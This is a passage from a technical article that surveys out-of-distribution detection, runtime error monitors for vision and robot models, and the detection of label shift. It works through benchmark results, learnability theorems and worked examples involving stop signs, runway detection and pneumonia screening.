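| Maximum softmax probability | 0.76 | 0.85 | 66% | 51% |
| Energy | 0.76 | 0.89 | 69% | 38% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.55 | 0.74 | 85% | 63% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.71 | 0.90 | 71% | 34% |
| SCALE | 0.81 | 0.97 | 60% | 17% |

The last two columns, labelled FPR95 in the original, give the false alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95% of novel inputs. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that OpenOOD's evaluation code counts novel inputs as the positives. The more common convention counts familiar inputs as the positives, which makes FPR95 a miss rate, so the figures are easy to misread when comparing papers.

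Detectors have improved much more on far images than on near ones since the softmax baseline of 2016. On the far sets, the share of pairs in the wrong order (one minus the AUROC) fell by about three quarters, from 14.8% with the softmax score to 3.5% with SCALE. On the near sets, it fell by less than a quarter, from 24.0% to 18.6%. The energy score clearly beats the softmax score on far images but does no better on near ones.

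An AUROC of 0.81 may sound respectable, so it helps to convert it into missed inputs. This requires an assumption about the shape of the scores. If the scores of familiar and novel images both follow bell curves of the same width, the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate is

miss rate = Φ(1.645 − √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For SCALE on the near sets, Φ⁻¹(0.814) is about 0.89, and the miss rate is Φ(0.38), or about 0.65. The detector would miss roughly 650 of every thousand near images, and by the same calculation about 180 of every thousand far ones. The assumption seems good enough for a rough figure. It also predicts that catching 95% of novel images means rejecting 65% of familiar images for the near sets and 18% for the far sets, and the measured values are 60% and 17%.

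Changes that improve detection of far images can worsen detection of near ones. Yahiaoui and colleagues' method records the range of each internal activation over clusters of training images and counts how many of these ranges a new image falls outside. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, adding activations from earlier layers raised the far AUROC from 0.835 to 0.900 but lowered the near AUROC from 0.796 to 0.771. Early layers respond to small patterns such as edges and colours, which near images share with the training data. A developer who tunes a detector on far images such as digits and textures could therefore make it worse at recognising near ones such as a stop paddle.

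Detector rankings also depend on the network. ASH, a method that prunes weak activations, reached an AUROC of 0.957 on the far sets with ResNet-50 and 0.516 with a vision transformer trained on the same ImageNet classes. On another transformer, the method of Yahiaoui and colleagues reached 0.83 on the near sets, the best near average in their ImageNet-1K comparison. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how they had been trained. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report that no detector was best for all 56. A published AUROC is therefore weak evidence of how well the same detector will work on another company's network.

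Wang and Xiao found an improvement that did not transfer to other benchmarks. They moved each image's features a few small steps towards the class the image already most resembled, expecting this to help familiar images more than novel ones. When they chose the number of steps using ImageNet data, the AUROC on separate ImageNet images rose from 0.718 to 0.729. The same rule lowered the AUROC on all three other benchmarks, in all nine runs. Novel images had also moved closer to the known classes, often by more than familiar images had.

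### Theoretical limits when familiar and novel inputs overlap

Some of this difficulty would remain with unlimited training data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, call detection learnable if some algorithm that sees only familiar examples gets as close as desired to the best achievable error as the number of examples grows. It has to do so for every combination of familiar and novel distributions under consideration, and for every share α of novel inputs. The error is

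error = (1 − α) · (error rate on familiar inputs) + α · (error rate on novel inputs).

Detection is provably not learnable in this sense if the familiar and novel distributions overlap and the available rules include one that is perfect on familiar inputs and another that is perfect on novel ones. The condition on the rules is easy to meet, since a rule that rejects everything makes no errors on novel inputs.

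Suppose that the same image of plain grey fog makes up 20% of familiar inputs and 50% of novel ones, and that the detector classifies everything else correctly. If a fraction α of inputs is novel, accepting the fog image gives an error of 0.5α and rejecting it gives 0.2(1 − α). Accepting is better when fewer than about 29% of inputs are novel, and rejecting is better above that. With 10% novel inputs, accepting gives an error of 5% and rejecting gives 18%. With 60%, the errors are 30% and 8%. The training data contain no novel inputs, so the algorithm cannot learn α or the 50% figure from them. Any single rule's error is a straight line in α, but the best achievable error follows the lower of the two lines and bends where they cross, so no single rule can match it for every α.

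The theorem is relevant to photographs of cats and dogs even though a photograph of one is never identical, pixel by pixel, to a photograph of the other. Most detectors work on features, and the three-class network gave dogs nearly the same features as cats, so the two distributions overlap for a detector that sees only those features.

Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be unlearnable even when no input belongs to both distributions, under mild conditions on the set of rules the algorithm may choose from. They show that it is learnable for images whose content and style both differ clearly from the training data, which is the far case. In a longer paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend the impossibility results to the AUROC and advise against expecting a detector that works everywhere.

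Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find these results too pessimistic. Several negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability, in which the number of examples needed may depend on the distributions. Detection is then learnable if a minimum distance separates familiar inputs from novel ones. Without such a gap or some other restriction, it is still not learnable, because any finite sample is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between familiar and novel inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because benchmark data have properties of this kind. A developer has least reason to assume a gap when novel inputs resemble the training data.

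Wang and Xiao prove the related result that no new score can improve on an old one for every kind of novelty. Suppose the new score reverses the order of one pair of inputs, x and y, where the old score ranked x as more familiar. If x is the only familiar input and y the only novel one, the AUROC falls from 1 to 0. If the new score keeps every pair in the same order, its AUROC is the same as the old score's.

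These theorems rule out any guarantee that covers every kind of novelty and is based only on familiar data. They do not give a miss rate for a particular car or camera, or rule out a good detector for a kind of novelty that the developers can describe.

### What must developers know about the novelty?

Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example in which the value of prior knowledge is easy to calculate. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector with an exact model of the familiar distribution, which flags inputs where the density is low, has an AUROC of about 0.86. It raises false alarms on familiar inputs far below 0, where novel inputs hardly ever occur. A detector that flags large values reaches 0.92 without any model of the familiar data, because its designer knew on which side the novel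 inputs would lie. Most proposals for improving near detection supply some knowledge of this kind, and they differ in how much they need and where it comes from.

In outlier exposure, developers add a collection of outliers to the training data and train the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes whenever it receives one. Li and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 with outliers from Tiny ImageNet. Detection improved on most sets of novel classes but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. The network's accuracy on valid images with a changed appearance also fell by more than 10%. In a car, this could mean better detection of unknown objects but lower accuracy in snow.

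Training an extra class for "anything else" also depends on the examples used. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "anything else". The network then assigned bottles and cans to the extra class but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

Other methods generate artificial outliers instead of collecting real ones. Wang and Xiao mention one that creates virtual outliers and another that adds an artificial prototype for everything novel. These methods still depend on an assumption about where novel inputs will lie, for instance just outside the clusters of familiar features. Outliers placed there could help detect a novel class that falls between two clusters, but they would not have helped detect the dogs, which lay inside the cluster of cats.

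Vision-language models such as CLIP are the most promising of these replies, because their features come from a much broader range of images than the classifier's own training set. They place images and texts in a common space, so a detector can check whether an image is closer to the names of the known classes or to a list of other phrases, called negative texts. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.842 with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data. In the comparison by Yahiaoui and colleagues, the best detector without a language model reached 0.794 on this pair. But on NINCO, one of the near sets for ImageNet, the CLIP detector scored 0.842, while the activation-range method of Yahiaoui and colleagues reached 0.876 with a vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

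CIFAR-10's frogs and trucks are new to a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, but CLIP's training data almost certainly contained many captioned pictures of both. The benchmark therefore tests whether the detector can recognise something outside a given list of classes, which is useful. It does not test whether the detector can recognise something nobody has photographed before, such as a traffic sign introduced next year, which would be new to both the classifier and CLIP. Detecting the stop paddle may require no more advance knowledge than a suitable phrase on the list of negative texts.

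Larger models and more data reduce the problem slowly. Li and colleagues found that even DINOv2, a very large vision transformer trained on internet images, lost enough information that their linear classifier still had an error of more than 5% on novel classes close to ImageNet. Measuring uncertainty about the model's parameters did not help. That uncertainty shrinks with more familiar data, and in their experiment detection got worse as it shrank.

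Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to choose a detector without using examples of novel inputs. They trained a predictor on results from one network design, using only measurements of how tightly each network clusters its training features, and applied it to another design. Its shortlists reduced the average gap to the best available choice by 55% to 80% compared with always using the strongest single detector. This is useful for a developer who has a new network and no novel data. However, the method can only select from existing detectors, and even the best of these misses many novel inputs that resemble the training data.

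### Faults in the benchmarks

Poor results on novel inputs that resemble the training data could also come from a faulty test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, July 2026) traces one such case. A detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326 when memos served as the novel class. This is far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and means the detector ranked a memo as more familiar than a familiar document about two times out of three. Memos were among the classes used to train the network, and the detector's reference data included them, so treating them as familiar was correct. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the same detector scored 0.911.

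Balachandran turned the case into a test for this kind of leak. It compares the best ordinary detector with a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups. The benchmark is suspect if the classifier separates the groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.95, while the best detector stays below 0.65. In a controlled trial, the test flagged 18 of 20 deliberately leaked settings and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean ones.

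In an audit of 24 standard pairs of familiar and novel image sets, the test flagged one, in which the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 was the novel set. The labelled classifier scored 0.953 and the best detector 0.635, both close to the test's limits. Balachandran found no leak in this pair either. The pair is hard because CIFAR-10's broad categories largely fall within the range of CIFAR-100's finer ones. The audit did not cover ImageNet-sized benchmarks, but it makes this type of leak an unlikely explanation for weak results on the standard CIFAR pairs, where the novel images resemble the training data.

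Some older test sets had a different fault. More than half of their supposedly novel images showed objects from the familiar classes, according to earlier work cited by Balachandran. That work produced NINCO, the hand-cleaned replacement. Both faults make a detector look worse than it is, so a developer who gets a very low near-OOD score should check the data before discarding the method. The most reliable check for a leak is to remove the suspect class from the detector's reference data and recompute the score, which does not require retraining the network. In the controlled trial, the best detector's AUROC was between 0.25 and 0.78 with the class included, and between 0.81 and 1.00 without it.

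## Does an unfamiliar input mean a wrong prediction?

Suppose a detector had none of these weaknesses, so that it rejected every unfamiliar input and accepted every familiar one. It would still not separate right predictions from wrong ones, because a model can succeed on an input unlike anything in its training data and fail on one that looks ordinary. Four outcomes are possible:

| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
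|---|---|---|
| Familiar input, accepted | Normal operation | An error gets through |
| Unfamiliar input, rejected | A needless rejection | The rejection prevents an error |

An error gets through if, for example, a branch half hides a stop sign, as in dozens of the training images, and the component answers "none". The detector could also needlessly reject a correct answer if a failing camera filter turns the whole image purple but the component still recognises the sign. The car then has to fall back on something cruder, such as braking, which can be dangerous in traffic.

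Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, distinguish a shift in the distribution from the competence of a particular model, two ideas often conflated under the term "out-of-distribution". Shift is suited to describing averages, such as a model's expected loss, while competence concerns the inputs on which the model's individual predictions can be trusted. A model can be incompetent on rare inputs without any shift, because a finite training set covers them poorly even when it comes from the right distribution. Competence also depends on what the prediction is for. A delivery drone's vision model might be accurate enough for cruising but not for landing.

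### Errors on familiar inputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, gave this second idea a name and a definition. If Ω(x) is the correct answer for input x, the scope of a model f is the set of inputs on which it is right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

An input is out of model scope if the network's prediction for it is wrong. Retraining the network changes its scope, even if the data stay the same, whereas whether an input is out of distribution depends only on the task and the training data. Others had already studied error detection, and Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their softmax score on both error detection and OOD detection. Guérin and colleagues argue that the real goal of a runtime monitor is to detect errors and that OOD detection is only a stand-in, so they measured how well it serves that goal.

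Deciding where "out of distribution" begins is difficult. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and 38%. These figures show no natural boundary. A detector that rejected every image at the first brightness step would discard about four correct predictions for each error it prevented.

In the main experiment, the researchers paired each of three familiar image sets with nine unfamiliar ones. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained the familiar test images after brightening, blurring or pixelation, and three contained deliberate attacks. Testing two network designs on the 27 pairs gave 54 scenarios. Because the researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count how many of the model's errors it would catch. With new classes, it caught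 a median of less than 93% of the errors. With altered images and attacks, it did worse and also rejected many correct predictions.

The 7% figure depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are in the test. If a fraction α of inputs is unfamiliar, and the model's error rate is g on those and e on familiar ones, a perfect OOD detector catches this share of all errors:

αg / (αg + (1 − α)e).

The network in the brightness test is wrong on 6.3% of familiar images and on every image from a new class. If half of the inputs belong to new classes, the perfect detector catches 94% of the errors, which is close to the published median. On a road, new classes would be far rarer. If one input in 10,000 belonged to a new class and the model erred on only 0.2% of familiar inputs, the same detector would catch about 5% of the errors. The published result therefore overstates the share of errors that OOD detection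 would catch, at least in a system that mostly meets familiar inputs.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, including the softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores, and found that they ranked differently at catching errors than at catching unfamiliar inputs. Outside-the-Box, a monitor that draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects whatever falls outside them, caught the largest share of errors. It did not stand out at catching unfamiliar inputs, so a developer who chose by OOD results would have had no reason to pick it.

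The two goals also require different reference data. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images. An OOD detector should treat those images as familiar, but an error detector should not learn to accept them. Removing misclassified training images before drawing the boxes takes little extra work. When Guérin and colleagues did this, the share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77% on average, and the precision of the rejections stayed at about 68%.

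### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues apply the distinction to an aircraft landing system. They divide monitors into three kinds by the information each one uses. An ODD monitor is a rule check on operating conditions such as the aircraft's position. An OOD monitor uses only the input, which it compares with the training inputs. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor uses the model's internal features or output for that input. Under this division, the softmax, energy, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores are all OMS monitors, although most papers call them OOD detectors. Dario and colleagues classify them this way because an unusual feature value could come from an unusual image or from the model processing an ordinary one incorrectly.

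The model in the experiment is a small object detector that draws a box around the runway in a synthetic image. The developers defined the permitted landing approach as a cone of positions and angles. They kept the 64% of the 12,212 images in the training collection that lay inside the cone and discarded the rest. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 other runways. A prediction counted as wrong if the model missed the runway or drew a box that did not match it closely. By this strict standard, the model failed on 20.2% of the test images.

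The ODD monitor rejected any image taken from outside the cone. The OOD monitor computed four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejected images with extreme values. The OMS monitor used boxes around the model's features, built using only correct detections. The table gives the results as percentages of all test images, except the last column, which is calculated from the others.

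| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors remaining | Correct predictions rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21% |
| OMS | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38% |
| ODD + OOD | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 21% |
| ODD + OMS | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 27% |
| OOD + OMS | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 26% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24% |

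Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another, with combined gains that nearly match the sum of the separate gains. For all three monitors, the separate gains add up to 12.7, and the measured combined gain is 9.7, about three quarters of that sum. The monitors overlap about as much as they would by chance, so none of them merely duplicates another. Separately, they caught 23%, 20% and 20% of the errors. Three unrelated monitors with those rates would together catch 51%, and these three caught 48%.

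The last column, however, shows that the ODD and OOD monitors did hardly better than chance. Since the model is wrong on 20% of the images, a monitor that rejected images at random would reject a wrong prediction about 20% of the time. All three monitors together rejected 41% of the images, but the error rate among the accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The OMS monitor alone lowered it to 18.1% while rejecting 11%. On ordinary test images, then, checking the model's own features found errors more efficiently than checking for unfamiliar conditions, which mostly reduced availability.

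On corrupted images, the order reversed and the OOD monitor did better than the OMS monitor. Dario and colleagues added brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur to the test images, each at three strengths, and ran both monitors on them. With the strongest noise, the model failed on 82% of the images. The OOD monitor rejected all of them, while the OMS monitor caught errors on fewer than 5%. They explain that an OMS monitor depends on the model's internals, which the corruption also disturbs. They therefore recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and leaving the finer decisions to the OMS monitor.

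The OOD monitor succeeded with noise because it rejected almost every image. With the weakest noise, the model was still right on 68% of the images, and the monitor rejected practically all of those too. With medium frosted blur, which resembles a view through frosted glass, the model failed on 39% of the images, but the monitor caught errors on only 6%. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable under corruptions that are rare in practice, but conclude that in normal use the monitors reject too many correct predictions for a safety-critical system.

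### Checking the features behind a prediction

Besides measuring how unusual a model's internal features are, a monitor could check whether the features that a prediction should rest on are present. Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*. They call it out-of-model-scope detection, a term that others use differently. In their sense, an input is out of scope if the network has not detected the relevant structure in it, such as runway edges and markings, even if the image looks normal and the output looks confident.

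The researchers' network locates the four corners of a runway. It divides the image into 256 patches and represents each patch by 384 numbers. The researchers learned 512 directions in this space, which they call atoms, and approximated each patch as a combination of at most eight. The images came from two simulators and two satellite services, and the researchers used this to separate task-relevant atoms from incidental ones. They called an atom contentful if it was active about equally often in all four sources, because it probably responds to runways, and stylistic if it was concentrated in one or two, because it probably responds to colour or rendering. Contentful atoms accounted for 82% of the final layer's reliance on atoms.

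This percentage is weaker evidence of a sound model than it appears. A second network, trained from scratch, reached 80%, but its average error on test images was 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the first. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the measure cannot explain the difference. They also note that if all four sources share a feature such as clear skies, the method would wrongly class atoms that respond to that feature as contentful.

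At runtime, a simple classifier checks which atoms are active. It treats the input as out of scope by default, and each active atom on its list can only make the input more acceptable. With a list of 34 atoms, it reached an AUROC of 0.96. The negative examples were image crops with all four runway corners outside the frame, so this figure measures how well the monitor detects the absence of a runway, not whether it detects when the network misplaces the corners of a visible one. Those errors matter too, since Valentin and colleagues note that an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres. An advantage over a distance score is that each alarm comes with a list of the missing features, which an engineer can inspect.

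### Does the change matter for the task?

Suppose a delivery robot learned to navigate in a building with white ceilings and now works in one with black ceilings. Nearly every image from its camera is unfamiliar, so a good OOD detector would raise an alarm in every room. These alarms are useless if the robot steers by the floor and the obstacles on it, but if it works out its position from dark lamp fittings against a white background, the black ceilings could send it into a wall. The detector's score might be identical in both cases, so someone has to find out whether the robot's behaviour depends on the ceiling.

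In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) count a new set of environments as out of distribution only if the robot's expected performance is worse there than in training. Performance might be measured by how close a drone comes to an obstacle. If the drone ignores colour and lighting, changes in those alone should not trigger an alarm, but an increase in obstacle density should. The detector compares measured performance on completed runs with a bound that the developers computed during training. Because it needs results from several runs, it is better suited to detecting harm across a whole stream of inputs than to rejecting a single dangerous input before the robot acts on it.

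*Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) tested how well ordinary detectors separate harmful from harmless novelty, using a simulated robot arm. The arm had learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to pick up a box and move it to a target. It succeeded in 99 of 100 undisturbed attempts. The researchers then made the box bigger or heavier, replaced it with a sphere, placed it near the edge of the table, or made it slide, and ran 100 attempts with each disturbance. They called an attempt critical if the box fell to the floor or dropped more than ten centimetres onto the table.

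| Disturbance | Successful attempts | Critical attempts | Critical attempts that a timely stop would have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigger box | 14 | 52 | 51 |
| Heavier box | 82 | 30 | 30 |
| Sphere | 56 | 36 | 32 |
| Box near the edge | 89 | 12 | 11 |
| Sliding box | 44 | 68 | 27 |

The arm sometimes dropped the box and still finished the task, so an attempt could be both critical and successful. Of the 500 disturbed attempts, 198 were critical and 302 were not. A perfect detector of disturbances would have interrupted all 500.

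The three detectors in the experiment looked good by the usual standard, with average AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.90 for telling disturbed time steps from undisturbed ones. The first measured the distance to the nearest training state, the second predicted the next several states from past ones, and the third predicted the next state from the current state and the arm's action.

Haider and colleagues then tested how well the detectors could prevent accidents. They replayed each critical attempt, stopping the arm earlier each time until they found the last moment at which stopping would still prevent the fall. An alarm counted as correct only if it came before that moment. On this measure, the detectors caught 52% to 65% of the preventable accidents on average, with false alarm rates of 81% to 85%. Haider and colleagues conclude that the detectors are sensitive to change but cannot distinguish dangerous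 changes from harmless ones.

Timing explains some of the missed accidents. The detectors received positions and movements but not weights, so a heavy box looked normal until the arm began to handle it. With the heavy box, the nearest-state detector caught 10% of the preventable accidents, and the detector that modelled the effect of the arm's actions caught 43%. The only fallback in this experiment was to stop the arm, which would have prevented fewer than half of the accidents with the sliding box, however early the alarm came.

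A signal closer to the task might do better. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes how to estimate progress from the internal features of a robot's control model. The estimate should stall when the robot can no longer advance the task. Without any disturbed training data, this signal reached an AUROC of 0.91 per attempt on one group of tasks and 0.85 on another. But these figures measure how well it detects disturbances such as blurred images, so it could still do poorly in a test like that of Haider and colleagues.

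### What an unfamiliar input does establish

The case for OOD detection is much better for new classes. In the experiments of Guérin and colleagues, the perfect detector was right to reject every input from a new class, because a classifier cannot correctly label an object whose class is not among its possible outputs. A network whose only classes are airplanes, cats and trucks mislabels every dog, including those whose features are almost the same as a cat's.

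This argument applies only when a component's possible answers don't cover every input. The stop-sign component can answer "stop sign" or "none", and one of the two is correct for any image. An image of a circus elephant walking along the road is unfamiliar, but "none" is still the right answer. A component that had to name every object in the scene would get the elephant wrong if it had no label for elephants.

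A second defence of rejecting unfamiliar inputs is that nobody has checked how the model performs on them, even if the model would get them right. Hodge and colleagues warn against treating "out of distribution" as a synonym for "unsafe", since a system can handle unknown situations well. They add that a safety case assumes an intended domain and cannot guarantee safety outside it. In the runway experiment, the model was right on 78% of the images from outside the landing cone and 80% of those from inside, but the engineers know this only because they had labelled images from outside. Before they collected and checked such images, they would have had no grounds for a claim about them, and the ODD monitor would have been right to reject them.

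In *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2022) describes a harder case where each condition is familiar but the combination is new. For example, developers might have tested a car in clear weather by day, in fog by day and in clear weather at night, but never in fog at night. Valentin asks whether such a combination should count as out of distribution even if the model performs well on it. Someone who wants to predict errors could reasonably say no. But a safety claim needs labelled tests showing that the model performs well in fog at night, and until those tests are done, the evidence doesn't cover that combination.

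The same difference in purpose weakens part of the criticism by Guérin and colleagues. If an OOD detector is meant to catch errors, it fails whenever the model makes an error on a familiar input. Those errors matter less if the detector is meant to show that validation conditions still hold, because the test set contained similar errors and the validated failure rate already includes them. That rate covers them only while they remain as frequent as they were in the test. Likewise, an alarm about a harmless black ceiling is a needless interruption when the goal is to catch errors, but a correct signal when the goal is to detect changed conditions.

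## When does a change in class frequencies show up without labels?

A detector that scores one input at a time barely responds to label shift, because the inputs are still of familiar kinds and only the mix of classes has changed. Suppose a model screens chest X-rays for pneumonia, and its detector flags 8% of images with pneumonia and 4% of images without. If the share of patients who have pneumonia (the prevalence) rises from 10% to 15%, the share of images flagged rises only from 4.4% to 4.6%. If the detector flags both classes at the same rate, the overall rate does not change.

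The change in class frequencies can still affect safety, as it did when it changed the number of missed stop signs per thousand kilometres. A model that misses one in ten cases misses 10 patients per thousand at the old prevalence and 15 at the new one.

A change in class frequencies can show up in the model's own predictions. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a model that detects pneumonia from images. It flags about 0.1% of patients for several months and then, in January, flags 5%. The model is the same, so the images must have changed. Under certain assumptions, the developers can work out how common pneumonia has become without any new diagnoses.

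### From predicted classes to true classes

Let ŷ = f(x) be the class that the model predicts. The model receives only the image, so the true class can influence the prediction only through the image. If the images within each class keep their distribution, the model makes each kind of mistake as often as before:

q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y).

The frequency of a predicted class during use is therefore

q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ|y) q(y).

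The same equation holds for the validation data, with p(ŷ) and p(y). Subtracting one from the other gives

q(ŷ) − p(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ|y) · [q(y) − p(y)].

The numbers p(ŷ|y) form the confusion matrix, which developers can estimate from labelled validation data. If this matrix is invertible, the class frequencies are unchanged exactly when the frequencies of the predicted classes are unchanged. Black-box shift detection is a window test that uses this result to compare the model's recent outputs with its outputs on validation data.

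With two classes, the calculation needs only three numbers. Let π be the prevalence, TPR the share of pneumonia cases that the model flags, and FPR the share of other patients that it flags. Then

share flagged = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR,

and a change in prevalence moves the share flagged by (TPR − FPR) times that change. Take a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. At a prevalence of 10% the model flags 18% of patients, half of them wrongly. At 15% it flags 22%. Going backwards, an engineer who sees 22% can compute (0.22 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 15%. The model does not have to be accurate for this to work, as long as its error rates are known.

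### What fails without each assumption

The derivation requires p(x|y) to stay fixed. Lipton and colleagues consider this reasonable where the class causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. If a new scanner changes how healthy lungs look in the images, the old confusion matrix no longer describes the model's errors, and the equations give a wrong prevalence.

Every class that occurs during use also has to occur in the validation data. Suppose a model sorts X-rays by diagnosis and patients arrive with a disease it has no label for. The model will assign their images to the diagnoses it knows, which can look like a change in how often those diagnoses occur.

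The confusion matrix is invertible only if the model responds differently to each class. For two classes, this just means that TPR and FPR differ. With more classes, it can be harder to see that the matrix isn't invertible. Suppose a model classifies lung images as healthy, bacterial pneumonia or viral pneumonia, but never predicts "viral" because viral cases were rare in training. It calls 10% of healthy, 90% of bacterial and 50% of viral images "bacterial". If viral cases rise by two percentage points and the other classes fall by one point each, the predicted frequencies stay the same. Lipton and colleagues suggest using the model's probabilities in such cases, since a class the model never predicts may still get a higher probability on its own images than on others. Merging classes also works, but it no longer gives their separate frequencies.

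Sometimes no model can recover the class frequencies from unlabelled inputs. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) states the corresponding condition on the inputs themselves: the distributions within the classes must be linearly independent. If viral images were distributed exactly like an even mixture of healthy and bacterial ones, even unlimited unlabelled images would not show how many were viral.

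### How many inputs does the test need?

Suppose the developers know the 18% exactly and test at the 5% level whether the recent share differs from it. For an 80% chance of detecting a share of 22%, they need about

n = [(1.96 · √(0.18 · 0.82) + 0.84 · √(0.22 · 0.78)) / 0.04]² ≈ 760 patients.

If the 18% comes from a validation sample no larger than the recent one, each sample has to be about twice that size.

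Detecting a change in the frequency of a rare class takes far more data. When prevalence doubles from 1% to 2%, missed cases per thousand patients also double, but the share of patients flagged rises only from 10.8% to 11.6%, because most flagged patients are healthy at either prevalence. The same test needs about 12,000 patients to detect this change. A clinic with 100 patients a day would wait four months, by which time a winter outbreak could be over. Counting true diagnoses would take only about 1,000 patients.

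A weaker model also needs more patients to reveal the same change. With a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30%, the rise in prevalence from 10% to 15% increases the share flagged by two percentage points, and detecting it takes about 4,400 patients instead of 760.

Lipton and colleagues found the same dependence in an experiment with handwritten digits. They removed some of the fives from the training and validation data but not from the test data, then compared the network's outputs on the validation and test data. With half of the fives removed, their test detected the change more often than a standard test on the images themselves, and nearly as often as a test that used the true labels. Their test had more power when the network had more training. The experiment shows how well the method works when its main assumption is true, because removing some of the fives doesn't change what the images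 within each class look like.

### One alarm with several explanations

An alarm from this test is good evidence that something has changed, whatever the assumptions. A fixed model gives the same distribution of outputs for the same distribution of inputs, so a clear difference in the outputs means that the inputs differ. Identifying what changed is harder. The table gives four states of the same clinic.

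| State | Prevalence | TPR | FPR | Share flagged | Missed cases per 1,000 patients | Healthy patients flagged per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 10% | 90% | 10% | 18% | 10 | 90 |
| More pneumonia | 15% | 90% | 10% | 22% | 15 | 85 |
| More errors on healthy patients | 10% | 90% | 14.4% | 22% | 10 | 130 |
| More pneumonia, more of it missed | 15% | 63% | 10% | 18% | 55 | 85 |

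The second and third states produce the same alarm. In the second, the validated error rates still hold, so the developers only have to recompute the totals for the new prevalence. In the third, the validated false positive rate no longer applies, and the developers need to replace the test report. A developer who mistook the third state for the second might adjust the model for a higher prevalence of pneumonia, which would make it flag even more healthy patients.

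In the last state, the model flags the same share of images as in validation, so a test on that share does not detect the change, even though missed cases rise from 10 to 55 per thousand. A test on the images themselves might detect it, since the pneumonia cases must look different if the model now misses more of them.

Even with full access to the inputs, it is not always possible to tell whether class frequencies have changed. Lipton and colleagues consider a model whose only input is whether the patient coughs. Suppose 90% of pneumonia patients and 10% of others cough, and the share of coughing patients rises from 18% to 22%. Three different changes could produce these same unlabelled data. If the symptoms within each group are the same as before, prevalence has risen from 10% to 15%. If a cold is making more healthy patients cough, prevalence may still be 10%. If the chance of pneumonia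 has stayed the same both for patients with a cough and for those without, as under covariate shift, prevalence is now about 12%.

*Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) explains when its test, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones, can identify what has changed. If p(x|y) is fixed, any deviation from the old distribution must come from the class frequencies, and if p(x) is fixed, it must come from p(y|x). Without either assumption, the test can establish only that the joint distribution has changed.

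Lipton and colleagues offer a partial check. The engineer estimates the new class frequencies, reweights the validation images to match them, and compares the features of the reweighted images with those of recent images. A large mismatch is evidence against label shift, but a good match does not confirm it, since the reweighted data in the cough example match perfectly under all three explanations.

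Medical evidence suggests that the assumption often holds only roughly. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* describes a review of 23 meta-analyses in which prevalence was associated with a test's sensitivity (its TPR) or specificity (one minus its FPR) in about one case in three. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point that prevalence rose. At that rate, if prevalence in the pneumonia example rose to 15%, the FPR would rise to between 10.5% and 12.5%, and the formula would estimate a prevalence of 15.5% to 17.7%, an error too small to hide the outbreak. But the same article mentions an exercise test for heart disease whose ratio of TPR to FPR was 17.0 in patients with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in those with higher blood pressure. A clinic that began to see more patients with high blood pressure could get a misleading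 estimate even if heart disease were no more common than before.

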